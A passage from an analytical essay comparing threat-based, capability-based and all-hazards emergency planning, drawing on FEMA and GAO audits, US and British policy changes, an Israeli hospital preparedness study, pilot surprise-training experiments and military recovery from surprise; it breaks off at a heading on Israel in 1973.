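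FEMA's third edition also standardised the wording of impacts and targets, so that each jurisdiction only fills in its own figures. In Washington Emergency Management Division's *Core Capability Development Sheets*, for example, the evacuation target has blanks for the amount of notice, the number of people to evacuate and the number of those with access and functional needs. Another target has blanks for the miles of road that crews must clear and the time allowed.

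Because the wording of the targets is fixed, federal officials can compare jurisdictions that would otherwise describe their aims in incompatible ways, but each jurisdiction still chooses its own numbers. A county that plans to evacuate 2,000 people may report that it has met its target while being much less prepared than a similar county that plans for 20,000.

### A worked shelter target

To illustrate the effect of scenario choice with one response capability, suppose a city has 12,000 shelter places and its planners consider three scenarios.

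| Scenario | People who need shelter | Compared with 12,000 places |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | 20,000 | 8,000 short |
| Chemical release | 5,000 | 7,000 to spare |
| Cyber outage | 0 | 12,000 to spare |

The planners set their target at the largest need, 20,000 places, and find a gap of 8,000. If someone removes the earthquake from the list, the target drops to 5,000 and the gap disappears, even though the city has the same residents and buildings and sits on the same fault.

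Adding scenarios doesn't necessarily protect the planners from this. If they added ten more and none required over 20,000 places, the target would stay the same.

The size of the gap also depends on the details of the earthquake. If it makes a quarter of the existing places unusable, 9,000 remain and the gap grows to 11,000. If it also causes the chemical release, and nobody is in both groups of evacuees, 25,000 people need shelter and the gap is 16,000. Planners who followed Davis would look at these variations before choosing how to close the gap. Buying 8,000 camp beds and finding buildings for them would be enough for the original scenario but for neither of the harsher ones. An agreement with neighbouring cities for 16,000 places might be cheaper and cover all three, unless the earthquake has damaged those cities too.

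Neither purchase helps in the cyber outage, when hospitals may need paper records and generators. Officials who use capability-based planning still have to decide how much of the budget each threat deserves. They make much of that decision when they draw up the scenarios, and it may attract less scrutiny there than in a budget debate.

### How real is the contrast?

A CSIS commentary calls the dispute between threat-based and capability-based planning "largely false", because both methods assess threats and differ only in how many they consider. Nobody now argues for planning around just two threats. The commentary considers it more useful to ask how to divide money between gaps that planners can already see and needs that a wider set of scenarios might reveal. It also argues that the term "capabilities-based planning" cannot be salvaged, partly because the Pentagon described it poorly in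 2001.

Davis had made much the same complaint in 2002. He called the comparison with threat-based planning a red herring, since no one seriously proposed to spend nearly $400 billion a year on general insurance against "the abstract possibility that some threat might conceivably arise". He thought planners needed concrete scenarios, partly because people worry more creatively about an event that seems real, but he objected to relying on just one or two. His method therefore offers little support to a city that wants to build generic capacity without asking which events it would be used for.

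Australia tried to go further. According to Young's *Capabilities-Based Defense Planning*, its defence planners in the late 1980s studied the country's geography and the forces of nearby states without judging anyone's intentions. They used this to derive "credible contingencies", then took into account how much money they expected to have over five years. They concluded that Australia should prepare first for low-level conflict and rely on good intelligence for warning of anything larger. Officials insisted that none of this was threat assessment, but Young was not convinced, because they also referred to "intelligent adversaries", which presupposes some idea of a threat.

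CSIS seems right about how planners decide what to buy, but its argument doesn't extend to the plans that responders use, which still differ in how much detail they give about each threat. Taliaferro and colleagues recommend threat-based planning when one or a few scenarios can describe the threats, and capability-based planning when the threats are varied and uncertain. They warn that the capability-based method needs committed leaders, clear policy guidance and skilled analysts, and that a country without these may spend a long time in "year zero". A small town is likely to have the same difficulty.

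Davis's own experience shows how hard it can be to credit a success to one method. In 1979 he was lead author of a Pentagon study of possible wars in the Persian Gulf, where the United States had almost no forces. The study led to ships loaded in advance with equipment for marine brigades, faster sea transport, and a headquarters that grew into US Central Command. The United States used these capabilities in the 1991 Gulf War. Although the study was about wars in one region, Davis counts it as an early example of capability-based planning. Planners measured progress by how many troops could reach the Gulf within a given number of days, and they intended the marine brigades for use anywhere in the world.

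However, the scenario in the 1979 study was an Iraqi invasion of Kuwait, which happened in 1990, so an advocate of threat-based planning could claim the same success. Davis has a partial answer, because after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan much of the Pentagon's work had shifted to the defence of Iran. The ships and headquarters were then useful in a different war from the one planners had focused on for much of the 1980s. But it was in the same region, which makes it a fairly easy test of whether capabilities planned for one war are useful in another.

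## What audits and policy reversals show about planning systems

Auditors can check, without waiting for a disaster, whether a planning system's list of threats has gaps, whether one kind of threat gets too much weight, and whether officials keep the plans and targets up to date. These checks don't measure how well people would respond, because a county may have a complete plan that nobody follows and a fire service with poor paperwork may respond very well. Policy reversals are weaker evidence. A government that abandons a planning method is dissatisfied with it, but the reasons may have more to do with money or politics than with how the method performed.

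### The Pentagon's return to named adversaries

The Pentagon adopted capability-based planning in 2001 and had largely turned away from it by 2009. Critics complained that it gave planners no basis for setting priorities. CSIS quotes Colonel Michael Pietrucha, who wrote in 2015 that the method had "effectively preempted strategy development". Another critic it quotes thought the method helped officials to justify large and expensive weapons programmes, and a third wanted threat-based planning back because it supplied clear benchmarks. A planner who knows roughly how many aircraft an enemy has can work out when to stop buying missiles, but one who aims to defeat air forces in general can always justify buying more.

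This complaint applies better to the Pentagon's practice than to Davis's method, which ranked options within a budget. But even with Davis's method, an armed service could argue for whichever weights favoured its own projects.

The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan sharpened the dispute. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Threats or Capabilities?* (2009), supporters of the ground forces argued that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had neglected troops fighting insurgents in favour of advanced systems such as the F-22 fighter. Ralph Peters, a columnist and retired officer, compared this to buying flood insurance while the house was on fire. General James Mattis suggested that the Pentagon might have lost public support when it stopped planning around identifiable threats. By 2009 Rumsfeld's successor, Robert Gates, was planning mainly for specific, current dangers. The strategy review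 then under way relied heavily on scenarios about particular countries, and Gates intended to add about 20,000 soldiers to the Army.

The magazine, published by an association that supports the Air Force, thought this went too far and recommended a mixture of the two approaches. Its main example was the 1991 Gulf War. Nobody mentioned Iraq at Dick Cheney's confirmation hearing as defence secretary in March 1989, but by the time war came he had the F-117 stealth aircraft, which a predecessor had ordered in the late 1970s. Like the 1979 study of the Persian Gulf, however, this example can support either approach, because engineers had designed the F-117 to get past Soviet air defences and Iraq had bought many of its missiles from the Soviet Union.

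The magazine also blamed threat-based planning for five surprises: the Gulf War, Kosovo, the attacks of 11 September, the Iraqi insurgency and the revival of the Taliban. The last two came after the Pentagon had adopted capability-based planning. They are weak evidence against Rumsfeld's method, because he had inherited most of his forces, but they show that planners were surprised under both methods.

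Mattis later became defence secretary, and in January 2018 he issued a National Defense Strategy that named China and Russia as the main priorities and put competition between states ahead of terrorism. Gates had already carried out much of this change nine years earlier, though commentators often describe the 2018 strategy as the return to threat-based planning. Mattis asked for forces that could defeat one major power while deterring aggression elsewhere and disrupting terrorist attacks, rather than going back to planning for two fixed wars. He also wanted to be able to move forces less predictably. Planners could again measure forces against named rivals, but they still had to consider many ways in which a war might start.

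The reversal is consistent with CSIS's 2017 argument that specific scenarios become more useful as planners become more certain about the threat, but that ignoring other threats is still unwise. By 2018 American officials were more confident than in 2001 about whom they might have to fight, which would justify a change of method even if capability-based planning had worked well in its time.

### Scenarios weighted towards terrorism

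By one count, twelve of DHS's fifteen National Planning Scenarios were terrorist attacks. The other three were an influenza pandemic, an earthquake and a hurricane. The planners wrote even the food contamination and animal disease scenarios as deliberate acts.

The bias probably had less effect on the list of response capabilities. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that most items on the draft list applied to natural and accidental disasters as well as attacks.

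Counting scenarios is also a crude way to measure bias in planners' numerical targets, because the most demanding scenario usually sets the target, as in the shelter example. An auditor would learn more by identifying that scenario for each target and asking how likely it is.

### Whether the assessments measured readiness

GAO repeatedly asked whether FEMA could tell how prepared the country was. In October 2010, GAO reported limited progress, largely because FEMA still had no measurable requirements for response capabilities and no way to test whether communities met them. Without these, Congress could not know how large the gaps were or what it would cost to close them.

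The community-set targets introduced from 2012 supplied some of the missing numbers. GAO examined the subject again in May 2020 and found that FEMA was collecting more quantitative data but had not worked out what it would take to close the gaps across all levels of government. It also found that from 2013 to 2018, states and cities put almost 90% of their federal preparedness grants into prevention, response and functions that support every phase of an emergency, even though they kept rating themselves low on some aspects of recovery and mitigation, such as housing people after a disaster.

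This was a useful finding about priorities, but it relied on communities rating themselves against targets they had chosen. Reviews of real disasters would be a better check because officials could compare a county's claims with its performance. GAO found that FEMA had completed such reviews for fewer than a third of the disasters since January 2017.

Ratings also go out of date. The Congressional Research Service reports that GAO has found that staff cuts at FEMA worsened long-standing workforce problems. An assessment that counted the lost staff would now overstate what the agency can do, even if it was accurate at the time.

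### The order to abandon all-hazards planning

In March 2025 President Trump ordered a change in the approach FEMA had followed for decades. The White House's *Executive Order 14239—Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025) requires the national security adviser to review federal policy on critical infrastructure and recommend how to "shift from an all-hazards approach to a risk-informed approach". A second review, of preparedness and response policies, must also recommend a move away from all-hazards planning. The order does not define "all-hazards" or "risk-informed", and it did not abolish any plan.

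Another clause could affect emergency plans more directly. The order criticises the "overlapping and overbroad" functions that federal officials use to organise their preparations, and it directs the Secretary of Homeland Security to propose changes. Cities might then have to rewrite their functional annexes to match.

The administration gave its reasons in the White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026), which appeared in June, about a year after the order's deadline. The administration argues that the all-hazards approach "has reached the limit of its utility". In its view, the approach suits isolated emergencies but not disruption that spreads between systems, and leaves the federal government paying for even routine incidents. The administration also points to the rising cost of disasters to taxpayers and wants officials to measure risk through realistic assessments instead of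 "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios".

The objection to extreme scenarios is partly valid, since a single one can inflate a target. But officials may dismiss scenarios as fantastical because they would rather not discuss them. The neglect of planning for post-war Iraq is a reason to take that risk seriously.

The argument about cost is weaker. The strategy contains no figures or case studies connecting all-hazards plans to higher spending, and the rules for federal aid are a more obvious explanation. Officials use a cost threshold to decide whether damage to public facilities justifies federal help. GAO and FEMA have both concluded that the threshold is too low, according to the Congressional Research Service. Raising it would shift costs to the states without any change to emergency plans.

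The FEMA Review Council, which the president set up in January 2025 and which approved its final report in May 2026, recommended raising the threshold. It also proposed replacing reimbursement for public facilities with a lump sum, paid in advance and based on the characteristics of the hazard and the number of people affected. States would get the money without waiting for inspectors to assess each site, but some earlier awards based on large initial estimates ran into delays and cost overruns. The report does not discuss the future of federal funding for reducing risk before disasters, which is surprising if the government wants to treat resilience as an investment.

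Emergency managers replied mainly by defending FEMA's capacity. Several of their organisations urged the council to preserve the agency's workforce after news reports of a proposed 50% staffing cut. The council received more than 11,700 public comments, and one outside group judged most of them "overwhelmingly supportive" of maintaining FEMA's capacity and of reforming the agency in good faith. Respondents also complained of bureaucracy, late funding and too little contact with local governments. These replies support keeping staff and money available for emergencies, but they offer little evidence on whether the all-hazards method works.

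Sharing specialist capacity is one argument for a large federal role. Suppose ten states each have a one-in-ten chance every year of a disaster that requires 100 specialist crews. If each state keeps its own crews, they need 1,000 in total. If the disasters are independent of one another, a shared pool of 300 would be enough in about 99% of years, even if all of a year's disasters happened at the same time. The administration wants states to rely on mutual assistance, with federal help as reinforcement. Mutual assistance could provide such a pool. Sharing would help much less in a pandemic, when every state may need its crews at once.

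The order also called for a National Risk Register to quantify natural and malicious risks to infrastructure and the people who use it. Its results are meant to guide federal budgets, state and private investment, and intelligence work. The national security adviser had 240 days, until November 2025, to coordinate its development. The strategy published seven months later still referred to implementing the register as a future step. US policy is to direct money to the largest risks, but the government will lack the list meant to identify them until officials complete and use the register.

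### Are "risk-informed" and "all-hazards" opposites?

All-hazards planning is mostly a way to organise plans, while a risk-informed approach is mostly for distributing money. FEMA had already combined them in THIRA, its risk assessment procedure for communities.

A risk-informed budget can even favour generic capacity. Suppose the hypothetical city expects average annual losses of $40 million from floods, $30 million from chemical releases and $30 million from outbreaks. For the same price, it can buy pumps that cut flood losses by 20% or a public alert system that cuts every kind of loss by 10%. The pumps save $8 million a year and the alert system saves $10 million. An official who spends on the largest hazard first will buy the pumps, even though ranking the purchases by how much loss they prevent would favour the alert system.

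The White House says it wants to find the investments with the highest returns, which implies ranking purchases. Much of what it asks for is generic capacity, including secure communications, early warning, stockpiles, mutual assistance and factories that can increase production in an emergency. Its wish to give states more responsibility also favors generic capacity, because a small state can't afford a separate team for each hazard and so has a strong reason to train the same people for several.

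An all-hazards planner keeps some capacity for events that nobody can quantify, whereas a budget based strictly on a risk register does not count an alert system's usefulness in emergencies missing from the register. The administration has not said how much it would spend on such emergencies.

### How Britain ranks risks and plans for all of them

British practice shows that governments can combine threat-specific and all-hazards planning. Officials assess the likelihood and impact of each serious risk in a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publish a version of it as the National Risk Register. Each risk on the list has a lead department that plans for it. The UK Government (2025) says in its Resilience Action Plan that it cannot predict exactly how risks will unfold, so it also builds common systems to deal with any of them, which it calls the "all hazards" approach. The plan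 also includes £4.2 billion for flooding and coastal erosion.

A ranked list still depends on its rules for admission. An official paper on the assessment method, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), gives what appear to be grounds for leaving a risk out. They include an impact too small to challenge central government, similarity to a more likely risk, and a probability below 1 in 100,000 over the next one to two years. (The paper gives the last figure as 0.00001%, though the correct percentage is 0.001%.)

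The probability rule seems reasonable. If officials left out a thousand unrelated events, each just under the limit, the chance of at least one happening in that period would be only about 1%. Excluding a risk because there is too little evidence to assess it is more troubling. A lack of evidence does not make an event unlikely, and unfamiliar hazards are the most likely to be left out for this reason.

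Officials revised the National Risk Register in July 2026, adding seven risks and removing disruption to Russian gas supplies, on which Britain had become less reliant (Cabinet Office, *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register*). One addition, "digital resilience failure", draws on the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update from a security company disabled computers around the world. Because this addition came two years after the outage, planners relying on the register in 2024 would have had to use general arrangements or plans written for something else.

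Britain tests its preparations separately from its list of risks. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a report on the plan's first year, the 2026 National Capabilities Assessment covered 23 response capabilities. Officials held sessions on each and compared the government's preparedness with reasonable worst-case scenarios, the worst plausible version of each risk. For the first time, they also had a dedicated red team to challenge their conclusions using structured techniques, with support from the Government Office for Science.

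The Cabinet Office does not say in its report which response capabilities did well or badly, only that the government is now addressing the "systemic findings". There may be good security reasons for this, since a list of weaknesses would interest a hostile state. However, outsiders can therefore judge only what the exercise covered, not its results.

A parallel assessment of local preparedness began with a pilot in September 2024. It started with evacuation and shelter, community resilience and local coordination, all useful in many emergencies. Later rounds covered fuel shortages, animal disease, cyber incidents, floods and other subjects, mostly named after a threat or a type of disruption. The British list of response capabilities therefore mixes generic and threat-specific preparation. The Cabinet Office says the exercise helped departments find gaps between local and national planning,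 which neither level could easily have seen alone.

The red team was still part of the government it was examining. The Covid-19 Inquiry had recommended an independent statutory body to assess preparedness for the most serious emergencies. The UK Government accepted the need for more outside scrutiny but refused to create the body, arguing that it could not hand over responsibility for its own plans. The recommendation does not seem to require that, because a body can assess plans without running them. The government chose panels of outside experts instead, and by July 2026 it had held a pilot but not yet launched the full programme.

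In the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2026), Sian Jones of the National Audit Office, which examines government spending for Parliament, described the British approach as generic capacity supplemented by bespoke plans. She said that government was generally much better at response than at preparation, and warned that responsibilities can be overlooked. For floods, they pass from the environment department to the Environment Agency and then to local responders. Her colleague Mfon Akpan said that a reasonable worst case does not give planners a full enough set of possibilities. The Cabinet Office is now reviewing the method, partly to consider several scenarios for each risk, and expects to make changes from 2027.

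*Are we ready?* (2026), published in November by the House of Lords National Resilience Committee, calls most current plans out of date because they deal with single emergencies rather than several that happen together or set each other off. The White House makes almost the same complaint about all-hazards planning, but the committee draws a different conclusion. It wants plans to be better connected, and it wants regular stress tests across several sectors. Its proposals include a single national strategy with common standards, as UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026) summarises. The British conclusion seems to follow more naturally, because officials have a greater need for shared arrangements if failures spread between systems.

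The committee also wants a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience. Angela Eagle, the security minister, had rejected a similar idea in July when she gave evidence to the House of Lords National Resilience Committee (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). She argued that connected risks need a minister who works across departments, and that an agency expected to handle everything would lack specialist knowledge. At the same hearing, Roger Hargreaves, the Cabinet Office director for civil emergencies, said that Britain had moved towards all-hazards planning before the end of the Cold War. His staff are now rebuilding the "war books", the operational plans for conflict, but he said home defence was still "one risk among many".

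Most importantly, Akpan thought the government handled well-known risks such as flooding very well but tended to struggle with unfamiliar ones. The Cabinet Office could not have tested this properly in its 23 sessions, because it measured preparedness against scenarios already in its planning assumptions.

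## Experiments and measurements of how far preparation transfers

To study how far preparing for one threat helps with another, researchers in Israel measured how ready the same hospitals were for several threats and checked whether hospitals that were ready for one were also ready for others. Aviation psychologists have run experiments in which they trained airline pilots for an emergency and then tested them in a version they hadn't practised. The British and American auditors did not measure how far preparation for one threat transfers to another.

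### The Israeli hospital study

Israeli hospitals follow an all-hazards policy. The health ministry tells them to base their preparations on mass-casualty events, such as bombings, and to change them only where a chemical or biological emergency requires it, for example to decontaminate or isolate patients. As far as possible, each member of staff reports to the same place in every emergency. *Evidence-based support for the all-hazards approach to emergency preparedness* (Adini, Goldberg and colleagues, 2012) examined whether hospitals that were well prepared for one of these emergencies were also well prepared for the others.

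Researchers examined 24 general hospitals with a 490-item checklist they had drawn up with the help of 229 experts. Of these items, 239 applied to every emergency, 67 only to mass-casualty events, 78 only to toxicological (chemical) events and 106 only to biological ones. Many items were concrete, such as having at least 15 protective masks immediately available in the emergency department and a nurse in charge who could use the public address system.

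Sixteen evaluators from the health ministry and the Home Front Command, the military body responsible for civil defence, read each hospital's written procedures and then visited the hospital. Each item earned full marks if it was satisfactory, 70% if it needed minor revisions, 30% if it needed major ones and nothing if it was unsatisfactory. Items the experts considered more important had more weight. Overall scores ranged from 32 to 100.

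The researchers then calculated rank correlations between the scores. A rank correlation of 1 means the hospitals rank in the same order for both emergencies, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. Adini and colleagues published no confidence intervals, so the intervals below come from a standard approximation, using the number of hospitals implied by each published p-value.

| Emergencies compared | Correlation | Hospitals | 95% confidence interval |
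|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-casualty and toxicological | 0.55 | 24 | 0.19 to 0.78 |
| Mass-casualty and biological | 0.54 | 22 | 0.15 to 0.78 |
| Toxicological and biological | 0.46 | 22 | 0.05 to 0.74 |

All three correlations are positive and statistically significant, but the intervals are very wide. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.55 means that, of two hospitals picked at random, the one better prepared for mass casualties is also better prepared for a chemical disaster about 69% of the time, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated. The figure would be 52% at the bottom of the widest interval and 79% at the top of the highest.

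### Other explanations for the correlations

Even a precise correlation would not show that preparing for one emergency helped with another. Well-run hospitals may do everything better, and Adini and colleagues acknowledge that strong leadership could explain their results. If management quality correlated at only 0.7 with each score, and nothing else connected the scores, the scores would correlate with each other at about 0.49, which is close to what the researchers found.

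The checklist may also have built in some of the correlation. If all the shared items count towards each emergency's score, the mass-casualty score has 306 items and the toxicological score has 317, with 239 of them in both. Assume for simplicity that the items have equal weight and that a hospital's result on one item says nothing about its result on another. The expected correlation is then

239 ÷ √(306 × 317) ≈ 0.77

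The same calculation gives 0.74 for mass-casualty and biological events, and 0.72 for toxicological and biological events. All three figures are higher than the correlations in the study, so the overlap could account for the whole result if the shared items count towards each score. Adini and colleagues do not say whether the items are counted this way, and if they are not, the overlap accounts for none of it. Repeating the analysis with only the 251 items specific to one emergency would remove the problem.

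An all-hazards planner might reply that this overlap is the reason to plan for emergencies together. By a simple count, the shared items make up between 69% and 78% of what a hospital needs for any one of the three emergencies. This is useful evidence of what experienced experts think the emergencies have in common, but they made that judgement while designing the checklist, and the hospitals' scores do not test it.

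Every hospital in the study was already following the all-hazards policy, so the study had no comparison group of hospitals that kept separate plans for each threat. Including one would have made the test fairer. The researchers were also not entirely independent, since their affiliations included the health ministry's emergency division.

The scores' main weakness is that they measure readiness rather than performance. The evaluators checked whether a hospital had trained its staff and stocked its masks, not how many patients survived. National preparedness indices have the same weakness. *Measuring healthcare preparedness* (Marcozzi and Lurie, 2012), a commentary on the study, called the evidence for much of health emergency preparedness "scant". David Marcozzi and Nicole Lurie were then senior American health officials responsible for preparedness, and had no obvious reason to play down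 the evidence for their own programmes. They said it was hard to show convincingly that preparations had prevented deaths and injuries, partly because few countries have faced many disasters.

They nevertheless welcomed the study as support for an all-hazards approach, which they equated with capability-based planning. They also suggested shortening the checklist with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying traits behind many measurements. Researchers could use this method to see whether the scores mostly reflect one general trait, such as good management, but they would need many more than 24 hospitals to get a reliable answer from hundreds of items.

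Adini and colleagues state that they did not measure how far preparing for one emergency improves readiness for another, but they advise policymakers to discourage separate plans for each type of emergency. Their correlations are too weak a basis for that advice, because they are consistent with either a lot of transfer or none.

### Training carried over more than equipment

The researchers also divided the checklist into written procedures, training and drills, staff knowledge, and infrastructure and equipment. They compared the score for each part with overall preparedness for each emergency. For example, they checked whether hospitals with better training for chemical emergencies were also better prepared for an outbreak.

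Comparisons within one emergency provide little information because the overall score includes the training score. The six comparisons between different emergencies for each part are more informative.

| Part of preparedness | Significant correlations with other emergencies | Size of those correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Training and drills | 6 of 6 | 0.44 to 0.57 |
| Written procedures | 3 of 6 | 0.44 to 0.58 |
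| Staff knowledge | 3 of 6 | 0.44 to 0.62 |
| Infrastructure and equipment | 1 of 6 | 0.51 |

Thirteen of these 24 correlations were significant. Chance alone would produce about one, so the thirteen are unlikely to all be flukes. But the researchers ran 36 tests in total without adjusting for the number, and none of the thirteen would remain significant under the strictest common correction. The overall pattern therefore deserves more confidence than any single correlation.

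The contrast between training and equipment is also less certain than it looks. With about 22 hospitals, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.42 to be significant, so equipment could have a correlation of 0.35 with preparedness for other emergencies and still be reported as unrelated. The researchers did not test whether the correlations for training were significantly higher than those for equipment.

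Equipment for mass-casualty events was not significantly related even to preparedness for those events. Adini and colleagues suggest this is because emergency departments use much the same equipment every day, so staff already know it well. Most hospitals may also have owned similar equipment. If so, equipment could not explain why some were better prepared than others, even if they all needed it.

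Written procedures gave mixed results. Procedures for chemical events were strongly related to preparedness for chemical events but not for biological or mass-casualty events. Procedures for biological events were related to preparedness for all three. Oddly, procedures for mass-casualty events were related to preparedness for chemical events but not for mass-casualty events. The researchers suggest that experienced staff rely less on documents in a familiar emergency and more in an unfamiliar one. That seems reasonable, but they thought of it after seeing the results and had no separate data to test it.

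It is still plausible that training carries over better than equipment. A chemical drill gives staff practice in calling in colleagues, sorting patients and reporting to managers, all of which they would also do after a bombing, while a decontamination shower has fewer uses. But researchers cannot tell from the hospital data whether drills made hospitals better prepared or whether well-run hospitals held better drills. To find out, they would need to control who gets which training.

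### Practised emergencies in unfamiliar forms

Airline pilots are good subjects for such experiments because they rehearse emergencies regularly, and a simulator can repeat the same emergency exactly. Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested eighteen working Boeing 747 pilots. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society reported the results in *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015). All eighteen pilots responded correctly when the emergencies matched those in training, but they often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies arose in unfamiliar ways.

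The pilots knew the correct responses, because they had just given them or were about to. They had trouble recognising which emergency they were in. Geven said that people have to learn this skill, and that predictable drills do not teach it. A city has the same problem if its exercises always begin with someone announcing a chemical leak. In a real leak, the first sign may be a call about a strange smell or several people collapsing in a car park.

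Casner and his colleagues did not report whether the unfamiliar emergencies had surprised the pilots. Landman, Groen and colleagues pointed this out in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017) and designed a more controlled test. They briefed 20 airline pilots on how to recover from a stall, in which the wings lose lift, and had them practise recovering from eight dangerous situations, including four stalls. Each pilot then faced the same stall twice, once with warning and once without.

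To create the surprise, the researchers told the pilots that the next part of the session was about illusions of movement. They asked the pilots to prepare to climb over a landmark, then to rate how sick they felt on a scale beside the throttle. While the pilots looked down, a sudden tailwind cut their airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds. Half the pilots had the surprise first and the others had the warning first, so practice could not explain the difference.

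The researchers scored four steps of the recovery, such as disconnecting the automatic throttle first and pushing the nose down before doing anything else. Pilots had significantly more trouble following the procedure when the stall was unexpected, although they had practised it in the same session. The surprised pilots were also looking away from their instruments, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of surprise. But the combination is realistic for planners, because people in real emergencies are often busy with something else.

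Training can also be too narrow because trainers keep choosing the same cause. The Flight Safety Foundation (1993) reported a Boeing study of rejected take-offs, in which the crew abandons a take-off and tries to stop on the runway. Simulator trainers had traditionally used engine trouble as the reason to stop, but about 74% of the cases Boeing studied had nothing to do with the engines. Burst tyres and other wheel failures accounted for 24%, almost as many as engine problems. A crew stops the aircraft in much the same way whatever has gone wrong, so practice with engine failures was probably still useful for stopping, though it was less useful for deciding whether to stop.

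### Practising with variation

Some of the researchers from the stall experiment then tested a possible remedy. They trained two groups of ten airline pilots to fly a simulated light propeller aircraft after an engine or rudder failure. Both groups flew fourteen practice runs, lasting about half an hour in total.

The group with fixed training knew which failure was coming and what to do about it, and repeated each failure several times before moving on to the next. For the group with varied training, the researchers mixed up the failures and changed their timing, the wind and the engine affected. They told these pilots only that something would go wrong, and explained each failure after the pilots had met it once.

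All the pilots then took off from a different airport. The right engine gradually lost more than half its power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised both failures, but not landing with both at once. The aircraft would become uncontrollable if they slowed down too much with the left engine at high power, so they had to work out a different way to land.

| Result | Varied training | Fixed training |
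|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 | 2 |
| Landed elsewhere | 1 | 4 |
| Lost control in the air | 0 | 4 |

This is a very large difference for half an hour of practice. Its true size is uncertain because each group had only ten pilots, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 27 to 86 percentage points. The researchers assigned most pilots at random, but moved two instructors and a pilot with extra experience of similar aircraft into the fixed-training group to balance the groups. If that affected the result, it probably helped the fixed-training group.

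Before this test, the pilots had faced another surprise, unrelated to anything they had practised. The airspeed indicator began to read too low, and the error grew by one knot every second. Pilots with varied training took an average of 118 seconds to identify the fault, and those with fixed training took an average of 136 seconds, but the difference was not statistically significant.

This second result is at least as important for emergency planning. Varied practice helped pilots deal with a new combination of failures they knew, much like a gas leak in an unexpected part of town. It did not clearly help with a problem they had never practised, but the test was too small to rule out a benefit. The data are compatible with varied training making pilots anywhere from 15 seconds slower to 51 seconds faster.

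The researchers did not train the pilots to full proficiency, and they tested them soon after practice, so the experiment does not show how long the benefit lasts. It also compared two ways of practising the same failures rather than general training with specific training, and the pilots in the more successful group still learned what to do about particular failures.

During practice, the pilots given varied training generally took longer to identify what had gone wrong. Officials who judge emergency exercises by how smoothly they run may therefore choose a scripted exercise over a more useful varied one.

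Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022), in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, reviewed this field for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They concluded that "if this, then that" checklists have been useful but will become less adequate as aircraft grow more complex, because nobody can list every state an aircraft might be in. They recommended more attention to flexible problem-solving. They also judged that a formal meta-analysis, which would combine the results of many studies into one estimate, was not possible. The evidence for varied training is promising, but there is no reliable figure for its average effect.

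### What the results mean for planners

Neither the hospital data nor the pilot experiment provides the transfer figure needed for the earlier break-even comparison. A correlation of 0.55 does not mean that preparing for one emergency gives 55% of the benefit of preparing for another. The pilot experiment comes closer because the researchers controlled the training and measured performance, but every pilot had practised the relevant failures. Without an untrained group, the effect of the practice itself is unknown.

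Researchers could measure transfer directly by training some hospitals for a chemical release, some for an outbreak and some for neither, then running the same outbreak exercise in all of them. Suppose the untrained hospitals scored 50 on average, those with chemical training 56 and those with outbreak training 70. Chemical training would then have raised scores by 6 points and outbreak training by 20, so chemical training would have provided 30% of the benefit of outbreak training. An experiment with 24 hospitals would reliably detect only large differences, so researchers might have to recruit hospitals from several countries.

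Until someone does this, the existing evidence is mostly useful for designing exercises. A city that already rehearses a flood every year could stop announcing the hazard in advance, start one exercise with confusing reports from the public, hold the next at night, and remove the usual commander from another. These changes cost little compared with new equipment. The simulator results give some reason to expect them to help with variants of known emergencies, but much less reason to expect them to help with an entirely new hazard.

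The results apply best to small teams that have to act within minutes, such as a fire crew, a hospital's emergency department or the night shift in a control room. A national government usually has more time and can call in specialists, so a few seconds of confusion matter less. But it has to coordinate many organisations, which a pilot alone in a simulator does not. Hospitals are more like governments in this respect because they have many departments to coordinate, but the Israeli evaluators did not observe the hospitals responding to an emergency.

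Officials also have to retain their skills for longer than the pilots, who faced their surprise within hours of training. Officials may go years between emergencies, and many will have changed jobs before the next one. Adini and colleagues could not say how often hospitals should hold drills, but they warned that staff lose emergency skills fairly quickly if they don't use them. A government that relies on training instead of detailed plans would have to keep paying for that training.

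A response to some threats fails without one specific piece of equipment, so these results don't justify spending less on equipment. Planners can look for training that serves several threats, but they have to check the equipment separately for each one.

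## Military surprise: what helped armed forces recover

Armed forces may have weeks or years to recover from a surprise, rather than the minutes the pilots had in the simulator. Unlike the pilots, though, they face an opponent who is trying to disrupt their recovery. Wars also show how whole organisations perform under pressure, but historians cannot rerun a war, so they have to compare cases that differ in many ways at once.

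### Finkel's theory of recovery

Meir Finkel, a colonel, headed the department that develops doctrine, the standard teaching on how to fight, for Israel's ground forces. In *On Flexibility*, Finkel (2011) argues that armies rely too much on intelligence and on trying to predict the next battlefield. He expects some surprises to happen anyway, so he wants armies to prepare to recover from them.

He describes four sources of flexibility. Doctrine should leave officers free to question the accepted way of fighting. Organisation and technology should provide a mix of units and weapons, so that an army has alternatives when its preferred weapon fails. Junior commanders should be able to think for themselves and act without waiting for orders. An army also needs a quick way to pass lessons from the units that learned them to those that haven't yet met the problem. All four are forms of generic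 capacity, since none depends on who the enemy is.

Raphael Marcus (2014), reviewing the book for the US Army journal *Parameters*, describes how Finkel graded the outcomes. An army recovers fully if it overcomes the surprise and devises a counter-move of its own. Neutralising the damage is the second-best outcome, and only reducing it is the third. An army that cannot reduce the damage has failed.

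Finkel applied this scale to seven cases. He counts four as successes: Germany's responses to the Soviet T-34 tank and to British chaff (strips of foil that blinded radar), and Israel's responses in 1973 to anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles. The other three are the slow British recovery from German armoured tactics in the Second World War, the French collapse in 1940, and the Soviet campaign in Afghanistan.

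### Israel in October 1973

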